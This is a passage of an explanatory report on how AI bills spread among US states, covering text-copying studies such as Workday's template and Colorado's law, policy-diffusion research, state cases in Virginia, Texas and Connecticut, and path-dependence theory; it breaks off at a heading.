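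According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the group alternated between sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Workday presented its approach at a meeting on March 1, 2024. The group did not adopt a model bill, but members could publish their own drafts, and the signers of the open letter planned to release some by January 2025. Participants agreed not to reveal who had said what, so outsiders cannot trace a phrase in a bill to a conversation in one of these meetings.

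In the letter, the signers stated three shared beliefs. One was that people have a right to know when AI is making a "consequential decision" about their lives. Another was that human oversight matters for important decisions and for critical infrastructure. They noted public concern about loss of control over AI, but did not include the risk of catastrophe among the three beliefs.

Critics attacked the group for opposite reasons. Maroney told the Associated Press in April 2024 that articles had accused him and Capriglione of peddling "industry-written bills", while an industry group was buying ads to defeat the legislation. By early 2025, opponents of state AI laws were accusing the Forum of using federal grants to import European regulation. Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, replied that over 90% of its funding came from the private sector, that no grant paid for the working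 group, and that lawmakers set the agenda. Polonetsky nonetheless withdrew the Forum from the group on February 25, 2025, saying misperceptions about the group could damage the Forum's wider work.

That April, Maroney said the group was "on pause", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the US Senate's commerce committee, was by then investigating whether the Forum had used federal money to push for AI laws. Maroney called the Forum's help purely administrative and expected another organization to take its place.

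### Which legislatures copy

Research on other subjects suggests that legislatures with few resources rely more on borrowed text. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez traced leaked ALEC templates into state legislation and found that legislators used them more when they lacked the time and staff to develop policy themselves. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared the wording of laws as they spread and found more copying in less professional legislatures, which have shorter sessions, lower pay and fewer staff.

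AI bills do not fit this pattern well so far. In the largest study of the question, six of nine bills that closely matched Workday's template came from California, Illinois and New York, which all have full-time legislatures. This is weak evidence against the earlier findings, because large legislatures introduce far more bills. A single member can also introduce a bill, so a copied bill may reveal more about that member than about the legislature. Comparing enacted laws would be a better test, but few states have enacted broad AI laws.

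### How to measure shared text

That study appears in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU has a stake in the subject because it supported one of the bills and criticized Workday's template, but the study's five-step method is mechanical, and the report describes it in detail.

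1. **Collect the bills.** The researchers searched a legislative database for bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 that used terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision". After removing budget bills and those from Puerto Rico, most of which are in Spanish, they had 1,804, of which 240 were in Congress.
2. **Shorten the long ones.** For the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words, they kept the opening and the passages around the search terms, on average 23% of the text.
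3. **Split the text into sentences.** They ignored any sentence of fewer than ten words.
4. **Score the similarity.** They compared each sentence in a template with each bill and gave the pair a score from 0% to 100%.
5. **Apply a threshold.** They called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more.

The score depends on how many characters one has to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. In its basic form, it is

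$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{combined length of the two texts}}$$

The study's version also lets a short sentence match part of a longer one, so a copied sentence still scores highly after someone adds to it.

For example, The Record quotes part of the disputed clause as "specifically modified to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision", which has 85 characters including spaces. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated Decision Tools Act* (2024), the same part reads "specifically modified to, make, or be a controlling factor in making, consequential decisions", which has 93. Turning the first into the second takes 13 insertions and 5 deletions. The similarity is 1 − 18/178, or about 90%, well above the threshold for a match.

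Two further comparisons show what the score can't do.

| Texts compared | Edits | Combined length | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday's clause and Illinois's | 18 | 178 | 90% |
| California's 2023 clause and Illinois's | 0 | 186 | 100% |
| California's clause before and after "substantial" replaced "controlling" | 16 | 186 | 91% |

Illinois's wording is identical to that of California's AB 331, which is almost a year older, so the Illinois sponsor may have taken it from California rather than from Workday. That would fit Workday's statement that it had not lobbied in Illinois. Both bills also exempt deployers with fewer than 25 employees unless their tool affects more than 999 people.

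The last row matters more for understanding what a law does. Changing "controlling" to "substantial" could decide whether the retailer's hiring software was covered, and both sides had fought over it, yet it barely changes the score. A computer can use this method to find bills worth comparing, but a person still has to read them to learn what they do.

### What the study found

The figures below count the bills that reached the ten-sentence threshold.

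| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%, match a template. Most AI bills are about other things, such as deepfakes or task forces, so this figure understates how much the templates mattered in their own field. But the 21 matches with the first two templates would still be less than 7% of the 319 bills that the researchers classed as consumer protection and system regulation.

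Legislators may have made even fewer separate decisions to copy. California's two matches with Workday's template are probably AB 331 and AB 2930, versions of the same bill that one legislator introduced in successive years.

Pham and colleagues suggest that bad publicity may have contributed to the fall in matches with Workday's template after 2024. That is plausible, but by then legislators could also draw on Colorado's law, which used a different test, and Bauer-Kahan had already abandoned the clause.

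The threshold also misses some borrowing. The Record had matched Connecticut's SB 2 to Workday's template, but the bill falls below the threshold in the Brown and ACLU study. The study used the latest version of each bill, and Maroney had rewritten SB 2 since The Record saw it. The union guide lists eleven states with "Workday bills", including Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia, but no bill from those five reached the threshold. Their bills may have taken their structure or a few definitions from the template without taking ten sentences.

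The main limitation for judging Colorado's influence is that the researchers compared bills with templates from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee and ALEC, but not with Colorado's law. Their results show how far text from those three templates spread, but not how many legislators copied from Colorado.

### Why a match does not show who copied whom

The Lawyers' Committee published its template on December 15, 2023, but four bills from that year closely match it. Most likely, the Committee borrowed some material from earlier bills. According to its summary, it built the template by surveying existing proposals and adopting concepts from them. Some legislators may instead have seen early drafts of the template, or added the matching text after it came out, since the study used each bill's latest version.

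In at least one case, a state bill influenced a template rather than the reverse. ALEC finalized its template in August 2024, and ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* notes that Utah's SB 149, from earlier that year, inspired it. The one Utah bill that matches the template is probably SB 149 itself, so assuming that matching bills come from templates would wrongly count Utah as a follower.

The Workday case is harder to settle. Pham and colleagues say they do not know whether or when Workday shared its draft with legislators, and three matching bills date from 2023 and may have influenced the template. In its June 2023 policy paper, Workday praised AB 331 as "a promising benchmark" because of its controlling-factor test. One would expect this praise whether Workday found the idea in California's bill or had suggested it to California first.

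Other evidence sometimes makes clear who copied whom. The federal AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in September 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's template almost sentence by sentence, leaving out its section on data security. The bill came nine months after the template and the Committee endorsed it, so there is little doubt that the template was the source, but few state bills come with this much evidence of where their text originated.

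### Definitions spread further than duties

A more recent study, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, presented at a conference in April 2026, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common.

California bills reuse definitions from one another. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7*, an analysis of a 2025 bill on AI in the workplace, gives almost the same definition of an automated decision system as AB 1018. The analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 947*, a 2026 bill, repeats SB 7's version. This reuse is unsurprising, since the same state agencies and courts would have to apply the definitions. But someone counting similar bills nationally could mistake it for influence between states.

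The conference paper is compatible with the Brown and ACLU study. If legislators mostly borrow definitions, few bills will share ten sentences with a template, even if many share one or two.

Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, that no state enacted a broad law like Colorado's in 2025. But they call Colorado's definitions "quietly influential", especially its focus on "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions". They see that influence in laws from five states, all with Republican-controlled legislatures.

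None of the five adopted Colorado's general duty on private companies to prevent discrimination. Utah's SB 226 used the idea of high risk to narrow an existing law requiring companies to disclose their use of generative AI. The amendment focused the requirement on interactions that people might rely on for significant financial, legal or medical decisions. Arkansas's HB 1958, Kentucky's SB 4 and Texas's SB 1964 deal with how government uses AI.

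Montana's SB 212 establishes a "right to compute", which prevents the state from restricting the development or use of AI without a compelling reason. ALEC also has a model bill for such a right. SB 212 requires a risk management policy for AI in critical infrastructure, though a plan written under federal rules is enough. Montana's legislators thus used concepts associated with Colorado's law in a law designed mainly to limit regulation.

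Some of Colorado's trigger spread, but the harm and the duties mostly did not. One likely reason is cost. A definition imposes no obligation by itself, and a familiar one saves drafting time and helps companies that operate in several states. A duty to assess software every year costs money, which gives businesses a reason to fight it. Gluck and colleagues found that sponsors of several 2025 bills removed or narrowed such requirements to get the bills passed.

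Borrowed definitions can still matter later, because a state that already defines a consequential decision in law could attach new duties to it with a short amendment. But a state can just as easily use the same definition to exempt everything outside it, as in the Utah law.

It's also unclear how much of this influence came from Colorado. Gluck and colleagues identify similar structures and terms in the five laws, but do not trace their wording to a source. The phrase "consequential decision" appeared in California's AB 331 in March 2023, and by that June, almost a year before Colorado acted, Workday was urging lawmakers to focus on such decisions. A legislator in Arkansas or Kentucky could have taken the idea from AB 331, Workday or state privacy laws.

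In at least one documented case, an advocacy group started from Colorado's law, SB 24-205. According to CWA's guide, Consumer Reports was drafting a model bill to improve on the law and planned to have the bill introduced in "friendly states".

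## Whether states learned from one another or imitated

Shared wording can show that a legislator borrowed from another state, but not why. A legislator may copy Colorado's definition of a consequential decision because it worked well there (learning) or because Colorado went first (emulation), and the text will be the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out whether the earlier law's results affected who copied it.

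### A state's chance of adopting a law

Researchers usually use event history analysis, a statistical method for studying when something happens, such as a death or a change of job. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, used it to study when states started lotteries. They treated each year a state had no lottery as a new chance to start one. A state left the data once it had a lottery, so New Hampshire, which started the first one in 1964, contributed a single observation, while states that still had no lottery in 1986 contributed one for every year studied.

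With a term for success added, a simple version of the model is

$$P_{it} = \Phi\left(a + b\,N_{it} + c\,N_{it}S_{it} + d\,X_{it}\right)$$

Here $P_{it}$ is the chance that state $i$ adopts the law in year $t$, if it has not already done so. $N$ is the number of linked states that already have the law, $S$ is a score for how well it has worked there, and $X$ stands for the state's own traits, such as its income and politics. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the total into a probability. We would expect $b$ to be positive if states copy one another whatever the results, and $c$ to be positive if they copy what works.

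Berry and Berry had no measure of success, so their model contains $b$ but not $c$. They treated neighboring states as the linked ones. Suppose a state is electing a governor this year and has average income, average finances and an average share of religious fundamentalists (who tend to oppose gambling). If two of its neighbors have lotteries, the total inside the brackets is about −1.72, which gives a 4.2% chance of adoption that year. Each additional neighbor with a lottery adds 0.25, so with four the total is −1.22 and the chance is 11%.

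| Neighbors with a lottery | Year after an election | Election year | Election year, poor state finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

Neighboring states influence a state much more when it has its own reasons to act. A governor who faces both an election and a budget gap wants new revenue that voters won't resent, and is then more likely to follow a neighboring state's example.

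The model includes the state's own traits because neighboring states tend to resemble one another. If two neighboring states start lotteries a year apart, one may have influenced the other, or both may have had the same budget problems. When Berry and Berry accounted for income, finances, religion and elections, the effect of neighbors remained.

But competition for lottery players would also produce a positive $b$, so a positive $b$ does not prove emulation. This ambiguity is common in the field. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, reviewed 114 studies and found that researchers used the same indicator for different mechanisms and different indicators for the same mechanism.

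### What the timing of smoking bans suggests

Shipan and Volden's study of city smoking restrictions used timing to try to separate learning from imitation. They argue that a city that wants to look like a bigger one will copy it quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence about a policy's effects takes months or years to gather and stays useful afterward. Imitation should therefore fade faster than learning.

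The table shows some of their estimates as changes in a city's odds of adopting a restriction in a given year. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The first row is their measure of learning, and the second is their measure of emulation.

| | Tested alone | Tested with the other mechanisms | The same, with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions cover ten percentage points more of the state's population | 49% higher | 38% higher | 28% higher |
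| The nearest larger city has a restriction | About three times as high | 58% higher | 28% higher |

The sizes can be compared across each row but not between the two rows. Much of the apparent copying of the big city disappeared once the model accounted for what other cities in the state had done. With the delay, the underlying estimate for emulation fell by nearly half and was barely distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for learning fell by less than a quarter.

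This supports the idea that the two processes differ, but the measure of learning depends on an assumption. Shipan and Volden did not observe how well each city's restrictions worked. They treated wide adoption as an opportunity to learn, and justified this by noting that cities rarely repealed these rules and that public health researchers had found them effective. They say that without such evidence it would be harder to tell what cities were learning. Colorado's AI law meets neither condition, because the state repealed it and nobody could study its effects.

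### Copying successes and dropping failures

Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) comes much closer to testing the success term. It studies the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which states insure children in poor families. States could design their own programs, and many changed them between 1998 and 2001.

For each pair of states in each year, Volden checked whether either had changed its children's health insurance program to be more like the other's. He used the share of poor children without insurance as a reasonable measure of a program's success. States with successful programs were more likely to be copied than states with failing ones, as we would expect if states learned from one another.

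Success mattered more for changes made by legislatures than for those made by administrative agencies, and more for changes that lowered a program's cost than for those that raised it. States followed others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors.

Volden (2016), in *Failures*, asked whether states also abandon policies that have failed elsewhere. This is closer to what happened with AI, since the claim about Colorado is mostly that other states learned what to avoid. The study covered policies for getting welfare recipients into work between 1997 and 2002, after the federal welfare overhaul. Volden took pairs of states that both had a policy and counted it as a failure if it did not get recipients into jobs, reduce the number on welfare or reduce poverty. When the policy failed in one state, the other became much more likely to drop it.

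According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a summary from Volden's university, states learned far less from others when they were more than 70 points apart on an ideology scale. Conservative states did not drop policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states. States with well-paid, professional legislatures also learned more than those with part-time "citizen" legislatures, and Volden named Virginia's as one that misses such lessons.

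Ideology also affects what politicians try to learn. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, studied cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich democracies. Such cuts are politically risky. In a 1996 survey covering 13 of these countries, an average of only 22.5% of people wanted the government to spend less on the benefits. Right-wing governments were more likely to copy cuts made in another country if the governments that made them were re-elected, while left-wing governments responded more to whether unemployment had fallen.

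Gilardi explains this with Bayesian learning, in which people combine new evidence with what they already believe. A right-wing politician who is sure that lower benefits reduce unemployment learns little from another study that finds this, but may be very interested in whether the cuts will lose votes. Left-wing politicians doubt that the cuts reduce unemployment, so evidence that they do so can change their minds. Two politicians can therefore read the same evidence carefully and still disagree. Gilardi also cites a model in which politicians with extreme views ignore evidence of effectiveness because no result would make them like the policy.

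### Whether the framing of an issue spreads

All these studies look at which policies governments adopted or dropped. But one state's law can also change how people elsewhere argue about the subject, even if no law passes there. This may be the more important effect of Colorado's law, since few states came close to enacting a similar one.

Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018), in *Policy Diffusion*, tested this on state smoking bans. They collected 52,675 paragraphs about smoking bans from newspapers in 49 states, published from 1996 to 2013. A statistical model sorted the text into twelve topics based on which words tended to appear together. They then examined how the frequency of each topic in a state's newspapers varied with the number of linked states that had already passed bans. The links came from a network that other researchers had built from the spread of 187 earlier policies, which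 connects two states if one has tended to follow the other, whether or not they are neighbors.

Their prediction was that learning would show up in the practical topics, where other states' experience can settle an argument. It did, in several places:

- Talk about harm to bars and restaurants declined as more linked states passed bans. Opponents had predicted that these businesses would suffer, and studies found that they generally had not.
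- Talk about casinos became more common. Research often found that bans did hurt them.
- Talk about enforcement increased too, which suggests that early bans had revealed some problems.
- Tobacco companies came up less often and electoral politics more often, so people may also have been learning about the politics of a ban.

For emulation, they predicted that arguments about health and individual freedom would fade as more linked states acted, because people would come to take the case for bans for granted. Instead, each topic came up about as often as before, and freedom remained the most common topic.

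If AI laws follow the same pattern as smoking bans, Colorado's example should have changed what people in other states said about compliance costs, small businesses and enforcement. It should have had less effect on whether they saw AI as mainly a civil rights problem. This extrapolates from one issue, and smoking bans, unlike AI laws, had a long record of results to argue about. Still, it suggests that a framing does not become accepted just because an early law contains it.

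### Studies of AI bills

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues used event history analysis to study what made a state more likely to pass an AI law in a given year. The factors they tested included whether a bordering or ideologically similar state had already passed one. Their data contain 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law.

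Neither made a statistically significant difference to whether states passed AI laws or introduced AI bills. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators feared voters would see AI as a threat to jobs. There was weaker evidence that states under full Democratic control passed more AI laws. In one of the two main versions of the model, a state was more likely to pass an AI law if its own legislators had introduced AI bills before.

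States may still have influenced one another. With so few laws, the estimates are very uncertain, and even a strong effect could easily have gone undetected. In the model of each state's first AI law, the estimated effect of a bordering state's law is 0.86, with a standard error of 0.94. The 95% range runs from cutting the odds of adoption by more than half to multiplying them by about fifteen.

The study also treats a law setting up a committee to promote AI as the same event as Illinois's restriction on using race in algorithms for hiring and credit. If states copied hiring rules from one another but set up committees independently, the model could fail to detect the copying. The data also end two years before Colorado passed its law, so they describe the conditions under which Colorado acted but not the law's influence on other states.

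Parinandi and colleagues also examined more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators. Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to support AI bills that protected consumers. Votes on other AI bills, which were mostly about economic development, showed no clear divide. A bill like Colorado's would therefore have met partisan resistance in many states even if Colorado had not passed its own.

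Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from newer data in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They examined 385 bills, but it's not clear how many years the bills span, because they give the period as January 2023 to October 2025 and also describe the data as covering the 2025 sessions. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions, such as a state being both wealthy and led by a Democratic governor, that go with an outcome.

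They found high numbers of AI bills in states with either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high income and a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations. Bills to protect individuals were most common in Democratic-leaning states that had high incomes but also a lot of poverty, notably California and New York. Numbers of bills were low in states with Republican electorates, and in poorer or Republican-governed states with older populations.

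Denford and colleagues did not measure what other states had already done, so their results can't show whether states influenced one another. They do show that states with similar traits could easily be mistaken for states imitating one another. Massachusetts and Connecticut, for example, share a border and both introduced many AI bills. In this analysis, their wealth and Democratic governors explain why both did so, even if neither followed the other's example.

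### Virginia: a similar bill and a veto

In February 2025 Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, sponsored by Michelle Maldonado. No other state came closer to enacting a law like Colorado's. The bill would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, though its test for how much the AI had to influence a decision was somewhat narrower. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24.

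The legislature can't have learned from the results of Colorado's law, because the law's duties were not due to begin until February 2026. It may have imitated Colorado, or the two states' bills may have had a common source. Maldonado and Colorado's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had both sat on the steering committee of the multistate working group and had access to the same ideas. Two people who develop a policy together and then introduce it in their own states are not really imitating each other, even if one gets it passed first.

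Virginia's legislators had one warning from Colorado, where Governor Polis had signed the law with reservations and asked for changes. They passed a similar bill anyway, which fits Volden's view that legislatures like theirs learn little from other states' troubles. It also fits the vote data, since Democrats controlled both chambers and may simply have wanted the policy.

In his veto message, Youngkin objected that the bill's framework was too rigid for a fast-changing industry and would be especially hard on startups and small firms. He also warned about its effect on jobs and investment, and argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. Polis had made similar complaints about compliance and innovation ten months earlier. But Youngkin could have reached these views without Colorado's example, because they are common among Republican governors and the businesses that lobby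 them.

The point about investment is closer to competition than to learning. A governor who expects companies to prefer states without such a law has a reason to reject it as long as other states lack one. Shipan and Volden found this pattern in smoking restrictions. A city's odds of adopting a restriction were 14% lower if it had three neighbors of its own size without one than if it had no neighbors nearby. In March 2025 Colorado was the only state with a broad law on AI discrimination, so if Virginia had adopted one, it would have had to compete for investment with almost every other state.

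### Texas: from duty of care to intent

Texas is a better candidate for learning, because the same legislator changed course. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the working group's steering committee, filed HB 1709 in December 2024. The bill resembled Colorado's law, with duties of care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. In March 2025 he filed a replacement, HB 149, which became law that June.

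HB 149 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The bill drops the general duties to assess high-risk systems and prevent discrimination. Under Colorado's law, a retailer would have been expected to check whether its hiring software scored older applicants lower for no good reason. The retailer would break the Texas rule only if someone meant to disadvantage those applicants, though federal employment law may still apply.

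This change addresses Polis's main objection, which was about intent. Capriglione knew the Colorado sponsors and could easily have followed what happened to them. If Texas had copied Colorado only because Colorado was first, it probably would not have dropped the part of the law that had caused Colorado the most trouble.

It's still hard to show that Colorado's experience made the difference. Business and conservative groups in Texas objected to HB 1709 directly, and a Republican legislature was unlikely to welcome broad new duties on companies. The earlier research also gives conflicting predictions. Gilardi's results suggest that a right-wing government would be attentive to political trouble elsewhere, while Volden's suggest that a conservative state would take little notice of a failure in a liberal one. A record of Capriglione or other Texas legislators citing Colorado as a reason for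 the change would be stronger evidence than either set of results.

The Texas case also shows a weakness in counting laws. A model that records only whether a state has passed an AI law would count Texas as an adopter and Virginia as a non-adopter, even though Virginia's legislators voted for a bill similar to Colorado's law and those in Texas dropped most of its provisions.

### Connecticut: three attempts

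Much of Colorado's text came from Connecticut's SB 2, so any influence between the two states ran in both directions. SB 2 passed Connecticut's Senate in 2024 but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened to veto it. He made the threat before Colorado's final votes, so the bill's first failure cannot have been a response to what happened after Colorado's law passed.

By 2025 James Maroney, the sponsor of SB 2, could draw on Colorado's experience. A pared-back version of the bill passed the Senate 32 to 4, but Lamont still opposed it and the House did not vote on it. Maroney may have cut the bill because of complaints about Colorado's law, but Lamont's opposition was more immediate and would have been reason enough.

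Connecticut passed an AI act in 2026. When the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, listed three state laws on frontier models that October, it did not include Connecticut's, but such a list could leave out a broader act with only a minor provision on frontier developers.

That act seems to have come more from a state learning from its own failures than from diffusion. Maroney had two sessions to find out what the governor and the House would accept. This fits one of the few positive findings by Parinandi and colleagues, that earlier bills in the same state can make a law more likely. The 2026 act is therefore weak evidence of Colorado's influence, whether as a model or a warning, unless its drafters took particular provisions from Colorado or left them out because of what had happened there.

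### Learning from a law that never took effect

In the model above, learning depends on $S$, the observed success of the earlier law. $S$ has no value for Colorado's 2024 law because no employer carried out an impact assessment under the law, no rejected applicant appealed under it, and the attorney general never enforced it. Nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination, or whether complying would have cost as much as businesses claimed.

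The small number of adopters is also a problem. When Virginia and Texas made their decisions, Colorado was the only state with a law of this kind, so the number of earlier adopters, $N$, was at most one for any state. Even with a perfect measure of success, researchers would have had only one example to study.

Trade associations predicted that Colorado's law would impose high costs, and civil rights groups predicted that it would catch hidden bias. Legislators had these forecasts before Colorado passed the law, and its passage did not make them more accurate. A legislator who changed a bill because of such forecasts was persuaded by an argument, perhaps sensibly, but did not learn from another state's experience.

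New York City provided some real evidence, since few employers there had published the audits that its hiring law required. A legislator could have concluded that a narrow definition lets most companies avoid the rules, or that audits are hard to enforce. Drawing either conclusion would be learning in the full sense, though from New York City rather than Colorado.

Legislators can learn from a policy's politics as well as from its results. Legislators in other states could see who attacked Colorado's law, how the governor reacted and whether its sponsor could defend it. Shipan and Volden count a policy's political consequences among the things governments learn about, and Gilardi found evidence that governments respond to them. The Center for the Study of Federalism likewise describes lawmakers following others because they expect a policy to help them get re-elected.

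The reply also weakens the test based on timing. Shipan and Volden point out that if lawmakers only want to know how to get a bill passed, they have the information they need as soon as another state passes one. A quick reaction to Colorado's law could therefore be learning about politics, even though a quick reaction to a smoking ban looked more like emulation.

So Texas may well have learned something from Colorado, but little political evidence was available in early 2025. Gilardi could observe whether governments that cut benefits had kept power. In Colorado, legislators from other states could observe mainly complaints from businesses and an unhappy governor. They could learn little from the complaints, since business groups had opposed the bill from the start and would presumably oppose its copies. They could learn more from Governor Polis, a Democrat who signed a Democratic bill and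 immediately asked the legislature to rethink it, which suggested that the policy would be hard to defend even among allies. The repeal in 2026 was a much clearer warning, but it came too late to explain what Virginia and Texas did.

Political learning is also a weaker reason to leave policy to the states. The usual argument is that states are laboratories, where one can try a law and the others can see whether it works. But states that learn only about the politics may abandon a law because it has effective opponents, without finding out whether it would have protected anyone, or keep a popular law that achieves nothing. Other states could learn from Colorado that a broad duty to prevent discrimination was politically difficult, but not whether its benefits would justify the difficulty.

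The claim is also testable only if political learning is defined narrowly. A definition that included every case of a legislator weakening a bill after a complaint would fit almost any history. Better evidence would come from people who supported a law like Colorado's and changed their minds because of what happened there. Maroney and Capriglione are the obvious candidates, but both also faced strong opposition in their own states, which could have produced the same changes.

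Texas's law took effect on January 1, 2026, so legislators elsewhere can now watch how its rule on intentional discrimination works in practice, something they could never do with Colorado's duty of care.

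## Why a first law can be hard to leave, and how Colorado replaced its own

Colorado's 2024 law gave other states no results to learn from, but it could still have limited what Colorado did next. Anyone who wanted a different law had to persuade a majority to abandon one that had already passed and that companies and advocacy groups were planning around. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have a theory of how early choices become hard to reverse. Colorado replaced its law after only two years, so it is a good test case for the theory.

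### How a small early lead can last

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur imagined buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Buyers have different tastes, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because parts and repairs are easier to find. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, every later buyer will choose it, even those whose tastes favor its rival.

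The same could happen with laws. Suppose some legislatures value a discrimination law three points more than a catastrophic-risk law, and others the reverse. Each state that already has one kind of law adds a point to that kind's value for other legislatures, because there is more text to copy and companies know the rules. Once four more states have discrimination laws than catastrophic-risk laws, even a legislature that prefers a catastrophic-risk law does better to pass a discrimination law, because the four added points outweigh its three-point preference.

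Arthur stressed that the winning technology need not be the better one, and that a subsidy that could have changed the outcome early may have no effect later. One of the article's examples is the light-water nuclear reactor. The US Navy adopted it early for submarines, and it came to dominate the industry, although some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors would have been better.

Arthur also worked on urn models, which show how much chance can matter. Put one discrimination bill and one catastrophic-risk bill in an urn. Each new state draws a bill at random, copies its framing, and returns both the original and the copy to the urn. The first state chooses discrimination with probability 1/2. If it does, two of the three bills are now about discrimination, so the second state chooses it with probability 2/3, and the third with probability 3/4. The chance that all three choose discrimination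 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

and the chance that all three choose catastrophic risk is the same.

| Choices of the first three states | If they copy from the urn | If each flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| All three discrimination | 25% | 12.5% |
| Two discrimination, one catastrophic risk | 25% | 37.5% |
| One discrimination, two catastrophic risk | 25% | 37.5% |
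| All three catastrophic risk | 25% | 12.5% |

Neither framing has an advantage at the start, but copying makes it twice as likely that the first three states all choose the same one. That lead also tends to last. If all three choose discrimination, the next state has an 80% chance of doing the same, and catastrophic risk has only a 1 in 16 chance of holding the larger share in the long run.

These results depend on the urn being nearly empty at the start. With ten bills of each kind, the chance that the first three states all choose discrimination falls to 1/7, close to the 1/8 that coin flips would give. In Colorado's case the urn was far from empty, since California and Connecticut had already produced similar bills and many states had privacy laws on automated decisions.

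States also have their own preferences. If each state copies only half the time and otherwise flips a coin, then after three discrimination laws the next state has a 65% chance of passing another, and the shares of the two kinds of law drift back toward half each. The urn also leaves out that legislatures can pass laws on both risks and can repeal a law.

### Politics and precedent

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's argument to politics. Arthur had traced lock-in to high set-up costs, learning by doing, the benefits of coordinating with others, and expectations about which option will win. Pierson argued that all of these are common in politics, and that mistakes are harder to correct there than in markets. A company with a bad product loses money, but it's often hard to tell whether a law is working,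 and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive later. Constitutions also deliberately make laws hard to change. A repeal has to get through the same committees, chambers and governor as the original bill.

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway applied the theory to courts in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001). Judges in common-law systems are supposed to follow earlier decisions, so the first court to resolve a question can influence the answer for decades. Hathaway also described a kind of path dependence where the order in which people consider options affects which one they choose.

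The argument from precedent is weaker for legislatures, which don't have to follow what earlier ones did. It would apply once courts had interpreted a statute's terms, but no court ever interpreted Colorado's 2024 law. The order in which laws are considered is more relevant. In 2026 Colorado's legislators were comparing a new bill with a strict law that was about to take effect. Some of them might have judged the same bill differently if the alternative had been no law.

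### Four ways a statute could bind later choices

The first possible reason a law is hard to leave is **reused definitions**. Other statutes, regulations and court rulings may come to depend on its terms, so that changing a term causes problems for them. Cross-references to the definition in other Colorado laws, or rulings that interpret it, would be evidence of this, but the same wording in a later law would not be enough.

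**Compliance spending** can give a company a reason to keep a law it would otherwise want replaced. Suppose the old law would cost a company $400,000 to prepare for and $50,000 a year afterward, while a lighter replacement would cost $150,000 to prepare for and $30,000 a year. Over five years the old law costs $650,000 and the new one $300,000, so the company prefers the replacement. But if it has already spent the $400,000, keeping the stricter law costs only another $250,000, which is less than the $300,000 for the replacement. Showing that this happened would require finding companies that had prepared for the law and then lobbied to keep it.

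A law can also create **defenders**, people who benefit from it and organize to protect it. Groups that blocked a repeal or forced concessions would be evidence of this. The evidence would be stronger if they acted because they stood to lose something the law had given them.

Last, **drafting from precedent** favors an existing text because editing is quicker than starting again. Evidence of this would be passages that survive although nobody had a strong reason to keep them. This is probably the weakest constraint, since a legislature that objects to a passage can easily delete it.

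### From delay to repeal

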